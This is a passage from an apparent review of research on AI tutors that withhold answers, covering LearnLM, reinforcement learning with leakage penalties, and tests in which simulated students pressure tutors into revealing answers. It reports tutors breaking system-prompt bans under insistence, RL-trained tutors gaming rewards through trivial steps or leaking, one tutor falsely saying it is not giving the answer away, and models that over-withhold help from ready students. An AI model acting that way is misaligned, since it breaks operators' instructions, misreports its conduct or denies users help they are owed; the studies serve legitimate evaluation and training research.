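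Their comments suggest that withholding answers also mattered, counting for LearnLM with some participants and against it with others. The researchers sorted a sample of 203 explanations by theme. Among people who preferred LearnLM, 34% of the explanations mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% among people who preferred another model. Many participants liked having to work through the steps. But one found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them, and another praised a rival that "gave me everything I needed when I asked".

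In a smaller study in medical education, eighteen medical students acted out scenarios with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine doctors who teach reviewed the conversations. Both groups favoured LearnLM on average. The doctors preferred it consistently, but the students' results were less certain and showed no decisive preference. The students' strongest average preference was for how enjoyable LearnLM was (+9.9%), which was larger than the doctors' preference for its teaching (+6.1%).

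*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), a later study by the LearnLM team, shows the contrast more clearly. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, which by then included LearnLM's capabilities, with four rivals in a similar design, using 49 scenarios and the same system prompts for every model. Educators who played the students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, as equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, but other experts who judged the same conversations by the same standard put Gemini first. After talking with ChatGPT-4o, one educator wrote that "a lazy student" would have loved it, but that it was a poor tutor.

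This matters for deciding whose preferences should train a model. A reward model trained on the judgments of people in the student's position would probably not have favoured Gemini's style over ChatGPT-4o's, whereas one trained on the reviewers' judgments of the same conversations would have. This supports the idea that feedback from people who want help now can teach a model to give too much of it.

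This support is still indirect, because the "students" were educators imagining what a student would want. Someone with homework due in an hour may care much more about getting the answer, while someone who has chosen to learn may care less. Three adults who took a Python course for the LearnLM-Tutor project said they did not want a tutor to give too much away, because they were proud of working things out themselves.

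In May 2024, Jurenka and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether to collect preferences from learners, educators or both, and how to combine them if both. Having raters judge how well the model follows instructions avoids that choice during training and leaves it to whoever writes the system prompt. In Google's scenarios, for example, a classroom tutor should follow the school's instructions whatever the student asks for, while a tutor for people studying by themselves has some freedom to side with the learner if the learner's requests conflict with its instructions.

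The LearnLM team doubts that a good prompt and a model that follows it are enough for good tutoring. In the 2025 study, they argue that questioning a student works partly because the student trusts and respects the teacher. Learners treat an AI system more like a service, so they are quicker to demand a shortcut or leave.

### From a separate model into Gemini

Google planned from the start to make LearnLM part of its other products. By the December 2024 report, it had added some of the data to Gemini 2.0. It also offered LearnLM to developers as an experimental model. In *LearnLM outperformed other AI models in a recent technical study*, Google promised to keep adding the improvements to Gemini. At its developer conference in May 2025, it announced that it was building LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5, according to Google's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*.

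The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit the claim that answering and tutoring can coexist. Chachcha (2025) reported in *Gemini for Education now has significantly higher limits to 2.5 Pro* that the model led both Google's learning evaluation and LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Most people who vote there want an answer, not a lesson. The tutoring data evidently did not stop Gemini from satisfying them, though we can't tell from the ranking whether it would have done better without those data.

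It is harder to say how much the data contributed to Gemini 2.5's tutoring. Leaving out ties, experts judged it the better tutor in 61% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, 71% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74% with OpenAI's o3 and 82% with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All of these rivals came from other companies, so the results reflect every difference between the models. With the same system prompts, experts ranked ChatGPT-4o, a newer version of GPT-4o, second for tutoring and the August 2024 version last. General changes to a model can evidently improve its tutoring a good deal, and some of Gemini's lead may have come from such changes.

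In August 2025, Google launched Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini app that asks questions and works through problems step by step. In *Guided Learning in Gemini*, Heymans (2025) wrote that Google developed LearnLM because better prompting alone had not been enough to create a meaningful learning tool. A week earlier, OpenAI had launched study mode using only a prompt.

Google's Guided Learning also needs a prompt. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) describes it as LearnLM plus "sophisticated system instructions", which direct the model to ask about unclear requests and to guide the user to a homework answer instead of providing it. Google developed the mode from an earlier learning coach in Gemini, whose users wanted help understanding ideas without becoming experts at writing prompts.

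Outside Guided Learning, Gemini still gave answers directly. Google illustrated the launch with the same physics homework problem in both settings. Guided Learning began to break the problem into steps, while ordinary Gemini provided the information at once. This is only one promotional example, but it is what the training method would lead us to expect. The model had already been trained on LearnLM's data by then, and it still needed an instruction before it would withhold an answer. Neither Heymans nor Meares gives figures for how often Guided Learning reveals an answer it should withhold.

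On its LearnLM page, Google still describes the improvements as available directly in Gemini and cites trials in schools, including one in the UK. Reviewers also continue to treat LearnLM as the basis of Guided Learning. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*, updated in July 2026, overstates the training by describing LearnLM as a family of models built for teaching "from the ground up". LearnLM began as extra data in the post-training of a general chat model.

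The company is now making the mode available to many more students. In November 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Guided Learning was coming to Google Search and to Google Classroom, the company's software for schools, along with changes to schools' AI controls. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the Classroom version is for schools worldwide, while the Search version is starting as a pilot in selected US schools.

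Moving LearnLM into the main models has made its effect harder to measure. In 2024, Google could compare LearnLM with the Gemini 1.5 Pro it was built from, but there is no public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained the same way without the tutoring data. The +13% from 2024 therefore remains the most direct estimate of how much such data adds beyond prompting, though it comes from a model several generations old.

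## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for giving the answer

LearnLM's preference data are private, so outsiders can't test how changing its training would affect it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a much smaller tutor with a one-line reward formula, in which one number sets the penalty for giving the answer away. They trained several versions of the same model with different values of that number, which makes their experiment the most direct test so far of how answer-giving depends on the reward.

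### The training loop

The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open model that had already gone through ordinary post-training. Another open model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays the student. They work on 10,000 maths problems that the student model solves in 1% to 60% of attempts, and the researchers kept 500 more for testing. In about half of the dialogues the student opens with an attempted solution, and in the rest the tutor speaks first. Each dialogue stops when the tutor ends it or after 16 turns.

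The tutor sees the problem but no worked solution, so it avoids Khanmigo's difficulty with answers in the context. Any answer it leaks is one it has worked out itself, and it gets about 66% of the problems right. Its system prompt forbids it to reveal the answer "at any point in time".

After the dialogue, the student attempts the problem eight times with the whole conversation in view. A 14-billion-parameter judge model then checks whether the tutor leaked the solution, which includes solving key steps without involving the student. It also checks whether the help was suitable, with short messages and most of the talking left to the student. The judge runs each check twice, and a single rejection fails the dialogue.

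The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The tutor holds eight separate dialogues about the same problem, which differ because the models choose their words partly at random. GRPO compares each dialogue's score with those of the other seven:

advantage = (score − group average) / spread of the group's scores.

Training makes the tutor's words more likely if they come from a dialogue with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. Every word the tutor wrote in a dialogue gets the same credit. Unlike SFT, this lets the tutor learn from its own conversations, including those that went badly.

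### The reward

The score for a dialogue is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

Here r_sol is the share of the student's eight attempts that are correct. The verdict r_ped is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue every time and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the penalty λ, which is zero or positive, before training. A dialogue scores r_sol, minus λ if the judge rejects it.

Suppose the tutor writes out the factorisation in one dialogue about the garden problem, and the student's solve rate afterwards is 0.9. In another, the tutor only asks questions, and the solve rate is 0.4. The leaking dialogue scores 0.9 − λ and the guiding one scores 0.4, so leaking earns the higher score only when λ is below 0.5. The leaking dialogue scores half a point more than the guiding one at λ = 0, but at λ = 1.5 it scores −0.6, a full point less.

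The break-even value is the difference between the two solve rates, so it varies from problem to problem. If the student has almost no chance of solving a problem without being told the answer, leaking can still give a higher reward until λ is close to 1. Above 1, every rejected dialogue scores less than every accepted one. Raising λ further doesn't change that order, but it makes the student's success count for less, because the penalty then accounts for most of the spread in rewards that GRPO divides by.

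The comparison within groups also limits what the penalty can do. If the tutor leaks the answer in all eight dialogues, every score and the group average fall by λ, so the penalty cancels out. GRPO can therefore teach a model to guide without giving the answer only if the model already does so in some of its dialogues.

### Results

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on the 500 held-back problems. They used a judge from a different model family than the training judge, so that a tutor would not score well just because it had adapted to the training judge.

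| Tutor | Answer leakage | Solve-rate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| RL, λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| RL, λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| RL, λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| RL, λ = 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| RL, λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
| RL, λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| RL, judge's verdict only | 3.4% | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 36.0% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after offline preference training | 35.6% | 16.4 |
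| SocraticLM | 40.4% | 15.9 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9% | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.6% | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.9% | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.0% | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 46.6% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 33.1 |

In this test, RL without a penalty tripled the tutor's leakage. With the penalty set at λ = 1.5, leakage fell to less than a fifth of its pre-RL level, while the solve-rate gain was still almost twice its pre-RL level.

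Leakage doesn't fall steadily as λ rises. It was 10.6% at λ = 0.75 and 18.4% at 1.0, then fell again. That rise is too large to be explained by which 500 problems were used for testing. The researchers warn that this kind of training can be unstable, so some of the differences probably reflect chance variation between training runs. The table supports a large difference between no penalty and a substantial one, but it isn't enough to determine whether 0.75 is a better setting than 1.25.

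The low leakage rates may also understate how often the tutor gives answers away. The paper prints a dialogue with the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone has pressed a calculator's square-root key instead of the square key and got 9, and the student must find what the correct key would have given. The tutor states that the correct answer would have been 81, adds "we're not giving the answer away", and asks for the answer. The student replies with 81, and the tutor praises them for figuring it out on their own. The answer the tutor gave away was also wrong, because 81 is the number that was entered into the calculator, and the correct answer is 81², or 6,561.

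### Answer-giving without human raters

The λ = 0 result bears most directly on where the direct-help default comes from. No human rated any of these dialogues, and with no penalty the judge's verdict had no effect on the score. The reward was almost entirely the student's immediate success, plus small terms for format and a 0.1 bonus for ending the dialogue early. Although the system prompt banned revealing the answer throughout, a model that had mostly obeyed the ban learned to break it in nine dialogues out of ten.

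The size of the gain suggests that the student was mostly copying. It solved a little under a quarter of the test problems by itself and nearly 60% after talking to the λ = 0 tutor, which is close to the 66% the tutor can solve.

So models can learn to give answers without raters who like complete answers. Any reward that goes up when the answer appears in the conversation could teach this. Answer-giving in commercial models is therefore weaker evidence of what their raters preferred, though the experiment doesn't show that those preferences had no effect. It also can't explain the original model's 29.3%, because Qwen's developers had already post-trained that model.

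### Why the other models leaked

The 29.3% probably measures how often the ban failed, rather than how often models give answers by default. The paper's only tutor prompt includes the ban, and the researchers describe ordinary models as leaking "even with engineered prompts", so the comparison models probably all had a prompt of this kind. Without the ban, they would presumably have given more answers.

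Larger Qwen models broke the ban on giving answers more often, with leakage of 41.9% at 14 billion parameters and 61.0% at 72 billion. This suggests that weak instruction following isn't the only cause of answer-giving, since larger models would be expected to follow instructions better. One possible reason is that a more capable model solves more of the problems and so has more answers to leak. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), a study of Socratic tutoring in Chinese science lessons, also found that an untuned 72-billion-parameter model did no better than a 7-billion one. Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will withhold answers, although Khan Academy's move to GPT-4.1 shows that a newer model can be much better at it.

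Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of training on the 7-billion-parameter model. For SFT, they had the model hold dialogues with the student and kept about 14,000 examples that the judge accepted. For offline preference training, they built 36,000 pairs of dialogues, one with a higher reward than the other, and used a version of DPO that works on whole conversations. Both tutors leaked six or seven points more than the original model. On 500 dialogues, that is only a little more than chance would produce, so the safer conclusion is that neither method reduced leakage.

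The preference result is weak evidence against preference training in general, because this run seems to have barely changed the model. On a separate benchmark of tutoring skills, the trained model's scores stayed within 0.02 of the original's on all nine measures.

The small loss of mathematical accuracy after RL may come from learning to withhold answers rather than from RL itself. On the tutoring benchmark's own maths problems, the version trained without a penalty (λ = 0) solved 86%, almost the same as the original model, while the two RL versions that did worse were trained with penalties of 0.75 and 1.25. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, RL lowered the score only from 77.9% to 77.3%.

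### When withholding stops helping

LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked the answer in only 0.9% of dialogues, but the student's solve rate rose by 4.3 points. The λ = 1.5 tutor leaked a little more and produced about five times the gain. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that Google's training may have penalised leaking too heavily, leaving LearnLM unable to help students who need more direct guidance.

The prompt may partly explain LearnLM's poor result. It bans revealing the answer at any point, even to a student who is stuck, and Google had trained LearnLM to follow such instructions closely. The comparison also favours the RL tutor, which was trained with the same student on the same kind of test. An independent reward model trained to recognise good teaching gave LearnLM the highest scores in the study.

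One of the researchers' own variants behaved much like LearnLM. When they removed the student's success from the reward and kept only the judge's verdict, leakage fell to 3.4% and the gain to 7.6 points. A tutor that isn't rewarded for the student's progress can satisfy the judge by asking polite questions that don't help the student. Withholding stops being useful when a bit more information would let the student continue and the tutor has no reason to supply it.

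However, the gains may not reflect learning, because the student is tested on the problem it has just discussed, with the tutor's words still in front of it. A tutor that reduces the garden problem to "what is 13 − 8?" would raise the score without teaching anything about quadratics. The researchers noticed shortcuts like this in versions trained with a low penalty.

### Training on preference pairs

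Other groups have trained tutors on stored comparisons between replies, which takes less computation than generating new dialogues throughout training. In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) made the comparisons without human raters. GPT-4 played both student and tutor in conversations about biology. For each reply, the tutor also recorded its assessment of the student, its chosen action and the state of the current subproblem. A smaller model, already fine-tuned on such conversations, replied to the same student messages. Wherever its records differed from GPT-4's, the researchers treated GPT-4's reply as the preferred one.

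With DPO, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with GPT-4's records 77% of the time, up from 64% after SFT alone. Mistral 7B improved from 65% to 74%. By the eighth round of a conversation, the SFT version of Llama had dropped from 75% agreement to 60%, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%. Agreement measures how well the models copy GPT-4's teaching decisions, not how often they give away answers, and GPT-4 isn't always a good teacher.

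Sonkar and colleagues came closer to measuring models' default behavior by using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They compared the perplexity of replies that hint at a correction with that of replies that give the solution too soon.

| Model | Hint after a wrong answer | Solution after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SFT | 1.77 | 2.44 |
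| Llama, SFT then DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Mistral, original | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| Mistral, SFT | 2.06 | 5.51 |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 1.86 | 5.49 |

The original models, both ordinary chat models, assigned almost equal probability to hints and solutions. SFT then produced nearly all of the difference, and DPO added little. These results don't fit the researchers' conclusion that the original models lean towards direct solutions and that preference training changes this dramatically. In the middle of a tutoring conversation, the models seem to have had no strong tendency to give the answer, so training had little to overcome. However, the test used replies written by GPT-4, and a model writing its own reply might still have solved the problem.

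Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, built their pairs around the student's next message. They collected candidate replies from human tutors and three language models, then scored each one as

score = w × chance of a correct next reply + (1 − w) × teaching quality.

A model trained on tutoring dialogues predicted the chance that the student would respond correctly, and GPT-4o rated teaching quality, including whether the tutor withheld the answer. The weight w, written as λ in the paper, was usually 0.5. It works in the opposite direction to the penalty above, since a higher value puts more weight on the student's success.

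The predicted chance that the student would reply correctly was 0.65 with the resulting tutor, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.49 with GPT-4o. The tutor withheld the answer in 99% of its replies, compared with 94% for the original Llama when its prompt contained the rating criteria and 90% for a version fine-tuned on human tutors' messages. These figures are for single replies, so the tutors could give away the answer more often over whole conversations.

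The training raised predicted success largely by teaching the model to ask easier questions. In one dialogue about strawberries that cost $50 a dozen, the human tutor told the student to try again, and the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.33. The trained model instead asked for $50 divided by 2, and the predicted chance was 0.84. That may be the right step for a confused student, but rewarding the next correct reply favours smaller steps, and a tutor who chooses the steps can do most of the student's thinking. Scarlatos and colleagues say the lack of real students is their biggest limitation.

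### A test that the student can't copy from

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test that had rewarded tutors so heavily for giving the answer. (Macina and Sachan also worked on the λ experiment.) After a dialogue about one problem, the student now attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story. A student tutored on the garden of 40 square metres might be tested on a garden that is 4 metres longer than it is wide and covers 60 square metres. Before the test, the researchers replace each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden", so the student can use only its own messages from the dialogue.

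They expected this to remove the benefit of giving the answer, but not necessarily to stop the tutor from giving it, so they added two conditions, which they call gates. A dialogue scores −0.2 if the tutor makes a mathematical error or gives the answer, whatever the student achieves. The rule against giving the answer is strict enough that a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" breaks it if the student has not yet thought of factoring.

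The recipe, called Eduardo, trains models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the next table, a gain of 0.25 means the student closed a quarter of the gap between its earlier solve rate and a perfect score.

| Tutor | Leakage | Gain on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Eduardo-4B | 31% | 0.25 |
| Eduardo-4B without the gates | 61% | 0.23 |
| Eduardo-4B tested on the tutored problem | 47% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B before RL | 98% | 0.19 |
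| Eduardo-14B | 32% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B before RL | 9% | 0.22 |
| Eduardo-27B | 9% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | 93% | 0.14 |
| The same model after the 2025 RL | 83% | 0.13 |

Removing the gates doubled leakage but left the gain almost unchanged. The simulated student did about as well whether the tutor guided it or told it the answer, so the learning reward did not discourage telling. Macina and colleagues conclude that a model does not unlearn a behaviour that doesn't lower its reward. This is plausible, but the 4-billion-parameter model is a poor test of it. Before RL, 70% of that model's messages reached the student empty, so nobody knows how often it would have given answers if it had worked properly. The comparison also uses only one training run per version.

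The 14-billion-parameter model went from 98% to 32%, the largest fall in the study. Cancellation within groups should have made this difficult. At a leakage rate of 98%, only about 30% of groups of 16 dialogues would contain even one that didn't leak, if leaks were spread evenly across problems. Those few exceptions were apparently enough to start from. (About a quarter of the original model's dialogues hit a length limit, which makes its 98% less certain.)

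The last two rows give reason for caution about all leakage figures. Qwen2.5-7B leaked the answer in 29% of dialogues in the 2025 study and in 93% in the later study, which used a different prompt, longer dialogues, a stronger judge and a stricter definition of telling. Under these conditions, the 2025 training reduced leakage by only ten percentage points and did not improve the student's success on the variant. Its advantage in the original study seems to have depended heavily on the test and the judge.

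The Gemini models show that a tutor can withhold answers and still be useful. They leaked about as rarely as the best RL tutors, and their students gained as much as most other tutors' students. The new prompt may have helped, because it lets the tutor demonstrate the key idea on a different example when a student is truly stuck. The 2025 prompt did not give LearnLM this option. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also leaked in only 9% of dialogues before any tutoring RL, so training had little leakage to remove.

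RL still changed how that model taught. On the decision points that Zhang and colleagues had collected from human tutoring, the share of its moves that supplied an answer fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, and the share that asked for a justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The reward doesn't explicitly favor asking for justification, but such questions probably increased it because students who explain themselves write more that they can use in the test. The model stopped setting independent work entirely, since the benefits of that work come after the single problem on which the reward depends.

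In the same data, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 for avoiding excessive help when given a plain tutoring prompt, and 0.81 with a prompt that spelled out the scoring criteria. About 100 steps of RL raised the plain-prompt score to 0.76. The detailed prompt therefore improved the score slightly more than RL did on this measure, though it had the advantage of describing the test. The trained model needed the detailed prompt less, as one would expect if RL had made restraint part of how the model tutors.

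### Several goals at once

A penalty for giving the answer doesn't work in every reward function. *Beyond Direct Answering* describes a 7-billion-parameter tutor trained with GRPO to guide students through science questions. The tutor beat a prompted version on one of the paper's two outcome measures, 0.633 to 0.400. But adding a penalty for directness made answer leakage worse, apparently because the penalty interacted badly with a reward term for engagement.

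Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *PEARL*, with eight goals that included accuracy, withholding and emotional support. They trained a 30-billion-parameter tutor first by SFT on another model's tutoring, then by RL. On their own reward model, SFT raised the tutor's score for withholding from 64 to 76 out of 100, so SFT doesn't always fail as it did in the λ experiment. RL on a simple combination of the goals then lowered the score to 74. Calculating the advantage separately for each goal before averaging raised it to 85, because a goal with widely varying scores could no longer outweigh the others.

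An outside judge scored the finished tutor 76.5 for withholding answers, up from 41.1 before training. GPT-5.1 scored 51.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.4 with a Socratic prompt and no special training. Prompting was therefore enough for Gemini but much less effective for GPT-5.1. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to its original model in about two-thirds of cases, counting ties as half. But they preferred both GPT-5.1 and Gemini to the trained tutor, even though GPT-5.1 scored lower for withholding answers, which suggests that they cared about other things as well.

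### What a simulated student can't do

All of these rewards depend on a language model standing in for a learner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the need for a believable simulated student the most overlooked problem in both training and evaluation. The Llama student's parameters never change. The researchers count the effect of a conversation in its context as learning, but that effect disappears when the context is removed, whereas a real student may forget the method within days or remember it for years.

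The student in these experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, does make real mistakes on these problems. But its errors may not resemble a 14-year-old's, and a tutor can become good at correcting just one model. Llama also doesn't get bored or embarrassed. It is prompted to cooperate with the teacher, so the training contains little of the pressure that a student with a deadline would apply.

A more elaborate simulated student helps somewhat. Chang and colleagues built one with traits such as perseverance and attention, and an explicit record of which skills it has mastered. Experts who saw single replies could tell them from real students' replies 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Chang and colleagues' tutor also improved when tested with two other simulated students. This makes it less likely that the tutor had merely learned to exploit one simulator, but those two students were also language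 models.

Training on records of real learners may be a better solution. *StudentSim* (2026) tested this in chess, where a program can score every move. The researchers fitted a simulator to real students' moves, then rewarded a tutor when its advice led the simulated student to a better move. In a human evaluation, this tutor beat one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, which suggests that a strong general model imitates beginners poorly.

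## Whether withholding survives an insistent student

A tutor that withholds the answer from a cooperative student, like those in the RL experiments, may still give it to one who keeps asking. A student with a deadline may respond to each of the tutor's questions about the garden by demanding its dimensions. After four demands, the conversation contains one early instruction from the developer and four later ones from the student that contradict it.

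In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations in four courses and found that real students mainly used LLM tutors to extract answers.

### Six tutors under pressure

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (April 2026), Zhao, Knežević and Käser at the Swiss university EPFL systematically tested whether tutors keep withholding answers when students insist. They used 240 school maths problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. Each tutor received the problem, its final answer and a system prompt that forbade it to state the answer and warned that students would try to persuade it. A conversation ended as soon as either side stated the answer. A program searched every message for the right number, and a 70-billion-parameter model then judged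 whether each match gave the answer away.

The researchers used several kinds of simulated student. One sent requests from a fixed set they had written, ranging from blunt demands to persuasion, regardless of the tutor's replies. Another was a 7-billion-parameter model prompted to get the answer out of the tutor. They also fine-tuned that model on conversations full of such requests. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer.

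| Tutor | Prompted student | Fixed requests | Fine-tuned student | Turns before a leak (fixed requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 10% | 40% | 34% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt only | 4% | 46% | 70% | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 14% | 75% | 82% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after tutoring RL | 17% | 75% | 83% | 7.8 |
| MathDial-SFT | 40% | 67% | 70% | 5.9 |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 64% | 70% | 2.3 |

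The low figures for the prompted student are misleading. With the first three tutors, that student stated the answer itself in 61% to 75% of conversations, usually by following the tutor's hints, which ended the conversation before the tutor could reveal the answer. Qwen2.5-32B rarely revealed the answer to the prompted student, but it did so in 70% of conversations with the fine-tuned student.

Only one pair in the table compares the same model before and after tutoring training: Qwen2.5-7B and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' RL tutor. Under the fixed requests, both leaked in 75% of conversations, though the RL tutor did so about two turns later. That delay is useful if the student works on the hints, but not if the student is only waiting for the answer. The test was hard for the RL tutor because its training had included neither an insistent student nor an answer in the tutor's own context.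 The result shows that restraint learned with a cooperative student didn't carry over to an insistent one, but leaves open whether RL with an insistent student would work.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the models that MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM were fine-tuned from, so we can't tell from these figures whether fine-tuning helped. Both fine-tuned models leaked more under the fixed requests than a Llama model with only a prompt. SocraticLM's leaks came after 2.3 turns on average, so they took little persistence from the student.

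### Reasoning before replying

The most effective remedy in the study was changing the prompt so that the tutor had to write down how it could guide the student, in a separate field, before writing its reply. The researchers compared this with a more elaborate set-up in which one model checked each reply for the answer and another rewrote any reply that contained it.

| Tutor and student | No remedy | Check and rewrite | Reasoning first |
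|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed requests | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned student | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fixed requests | 46% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned student | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed requests | 75% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned student | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned student | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Size alone did not reduce leakage. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked more often than the 32-billion one with or without a remedy, although reasoning first cut its leakage to a tenth. The larger models could evidently withhold the answer but mostly failed to when they replied at once. The remedy also worked outside mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter tutor and the fine-tuned student, it cut leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions and from 88% to 41% on programming tasks. Programming answers were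 harder to protect because the tutor's hints turned into pseudocode, then code fragments, and finally a working program.

These percentages count only disclosures of the final answer, so a tutor that writes (w + 8)(w − 5) = 0 for the garden problem and stops there counts as leaking nothing. The researchers left the quality of the hints to later work, so the tutor that scored 2% may have succeeded in some cases by giving away nearly everything, or by giving no help at all.

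### Stronger and newer models

GPT-5 did far better than the open models without any remedy. Against the fine-tuned student, it leaked the answer in 4.58% of conversations, after 5.09 turns on average. (Both figures fit 11 leaks in 240 conversations.) But some of its hints gave away too much. In one conversation it told the student that the answer lay between 9 and 11, which leaves 10 as the only whole number. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as a leak, because the tutor had not stated the answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tutors, uses a stricter definition that includes near-equivalent forms of the answer and key intermediate results. GPT-5's rate would probably be higher under that definition, but nobody has calculated it.

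GPT-5 reasons before it replies, so its advantage may partly come from having the same remedy built in. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, yet it withheld solutions far less often under pressure in a test by a different team. In *SHAPE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave tutors linear algebra problems, each paired with a list of what the student had already mastered. The tutor was supposed to withhold the solution only if the student lacked a prerequisite. The researchers then added a short piece of pressure to the student's question, in one of two forms. The table shows how often each tutor withheld the solution when it should have. The last column is for a version in which a separate step decided whether the student was ready for an answer.

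| Tutor | No added pressure | Worse of the two forms | Worse of the two, with a separate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 24% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% | 1% |

Gemini's fall is the most surprising, since Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on LearnLM's data to make it follow teaching instructions, and the tutoring prompts in *SHAPE* drew on Google's LearnLM instructions. One extra passage in a single message was enough to override them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Opus partly because it refused too often. Without pressure, it gave a solution to only 39% of the students who were ready for one, while GPT-5 gave one to all of them.

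Gemini 2.5 Pro did best under milder pressure. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-Eval*, simulated a student who picked one of nine behaviours at random on every turn, including nudging the tutor for the answer. With a brief tutoring prompt, Gemini followed the relevant teaching rules in 75% of the checks on its replies to nudges, compared with 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64% for GPT-5. When the prompt spelled out all twelve rules, Gemini rose to 86% and Claude to 84%. GPT-5 fell to 56%, but it had returned empty replies on 265 of 650 turns, so the drop is weak evidence about its willingness to withhold. Because this student usually moved on at the next turn, the test measures how a tutor responds to being asked once, and a fuller prompt is an easy improvement at that level of pressure.

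In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested Gemini 3.5, the newest tutor covered here, with 480 attempts to extract an answer, using twelve kinds of attempt on each of 40 problems. He counted decisive steps as leaks, as well as final answers. At least two of three judge models found a leak in 42 attempts, or 9%. The rate was 7% when the student sent a single message and 12.5% when the pressure built up over several messages.

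The 9% is only a rough guide because the three automatic judges disagreed widely. One flagged 275 of the 480 attempts, another 41 and the third 16. Three people then rated a sample and, by majority vote, found leaks in 32 of 117 unguarded cases. Across the whole sample, a majority of the automatic judges had caught only about a tenth of the leaks that the human majority found. Gemini 3.5 therefore probably leaked in well over 9% of attempts. None of these tests included the newer models of autumn 2026.

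### An old habit or the latest request

A tutor might give in for either of two reasons. The system prompt may only have suppressed the model's default of helping directly, which returns under pressure. Or the default may matter little, and the model may be obeying whoever gave the most recent instruction.

Qwen3-80B seems to follow the latest request without judgement, whether it comes from the tutoring prompt or the student. Without pressure, it withheld the solution from almost everyone in *SHAPE*, including 99% of the students who were ready for it. With either form of pressure, it gave the solution to almost everyone. Macina and colleagues also cite research in which models adjusted too much to recent messages as conversations grew longer.

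Obedience alone doesn't explain the leaks, though, because blunt demands didn't always work best. The fixed set of blunt demands got the answer from Qwen2.5-7B in 77% of conversations, but from Qwen2.5-32B in only 6% and from Llama 3.1 8B in 11%. Persuasion that supplied a reason for giving the answer succeeded with those two models in 71% and 51% of conversations. Another kind of message never directly asked the tutor for the answer, so it gave no order to obey, yet it produced leaks in 64% of conversations on average across the six tutors, compared with 50% for blunt demands.

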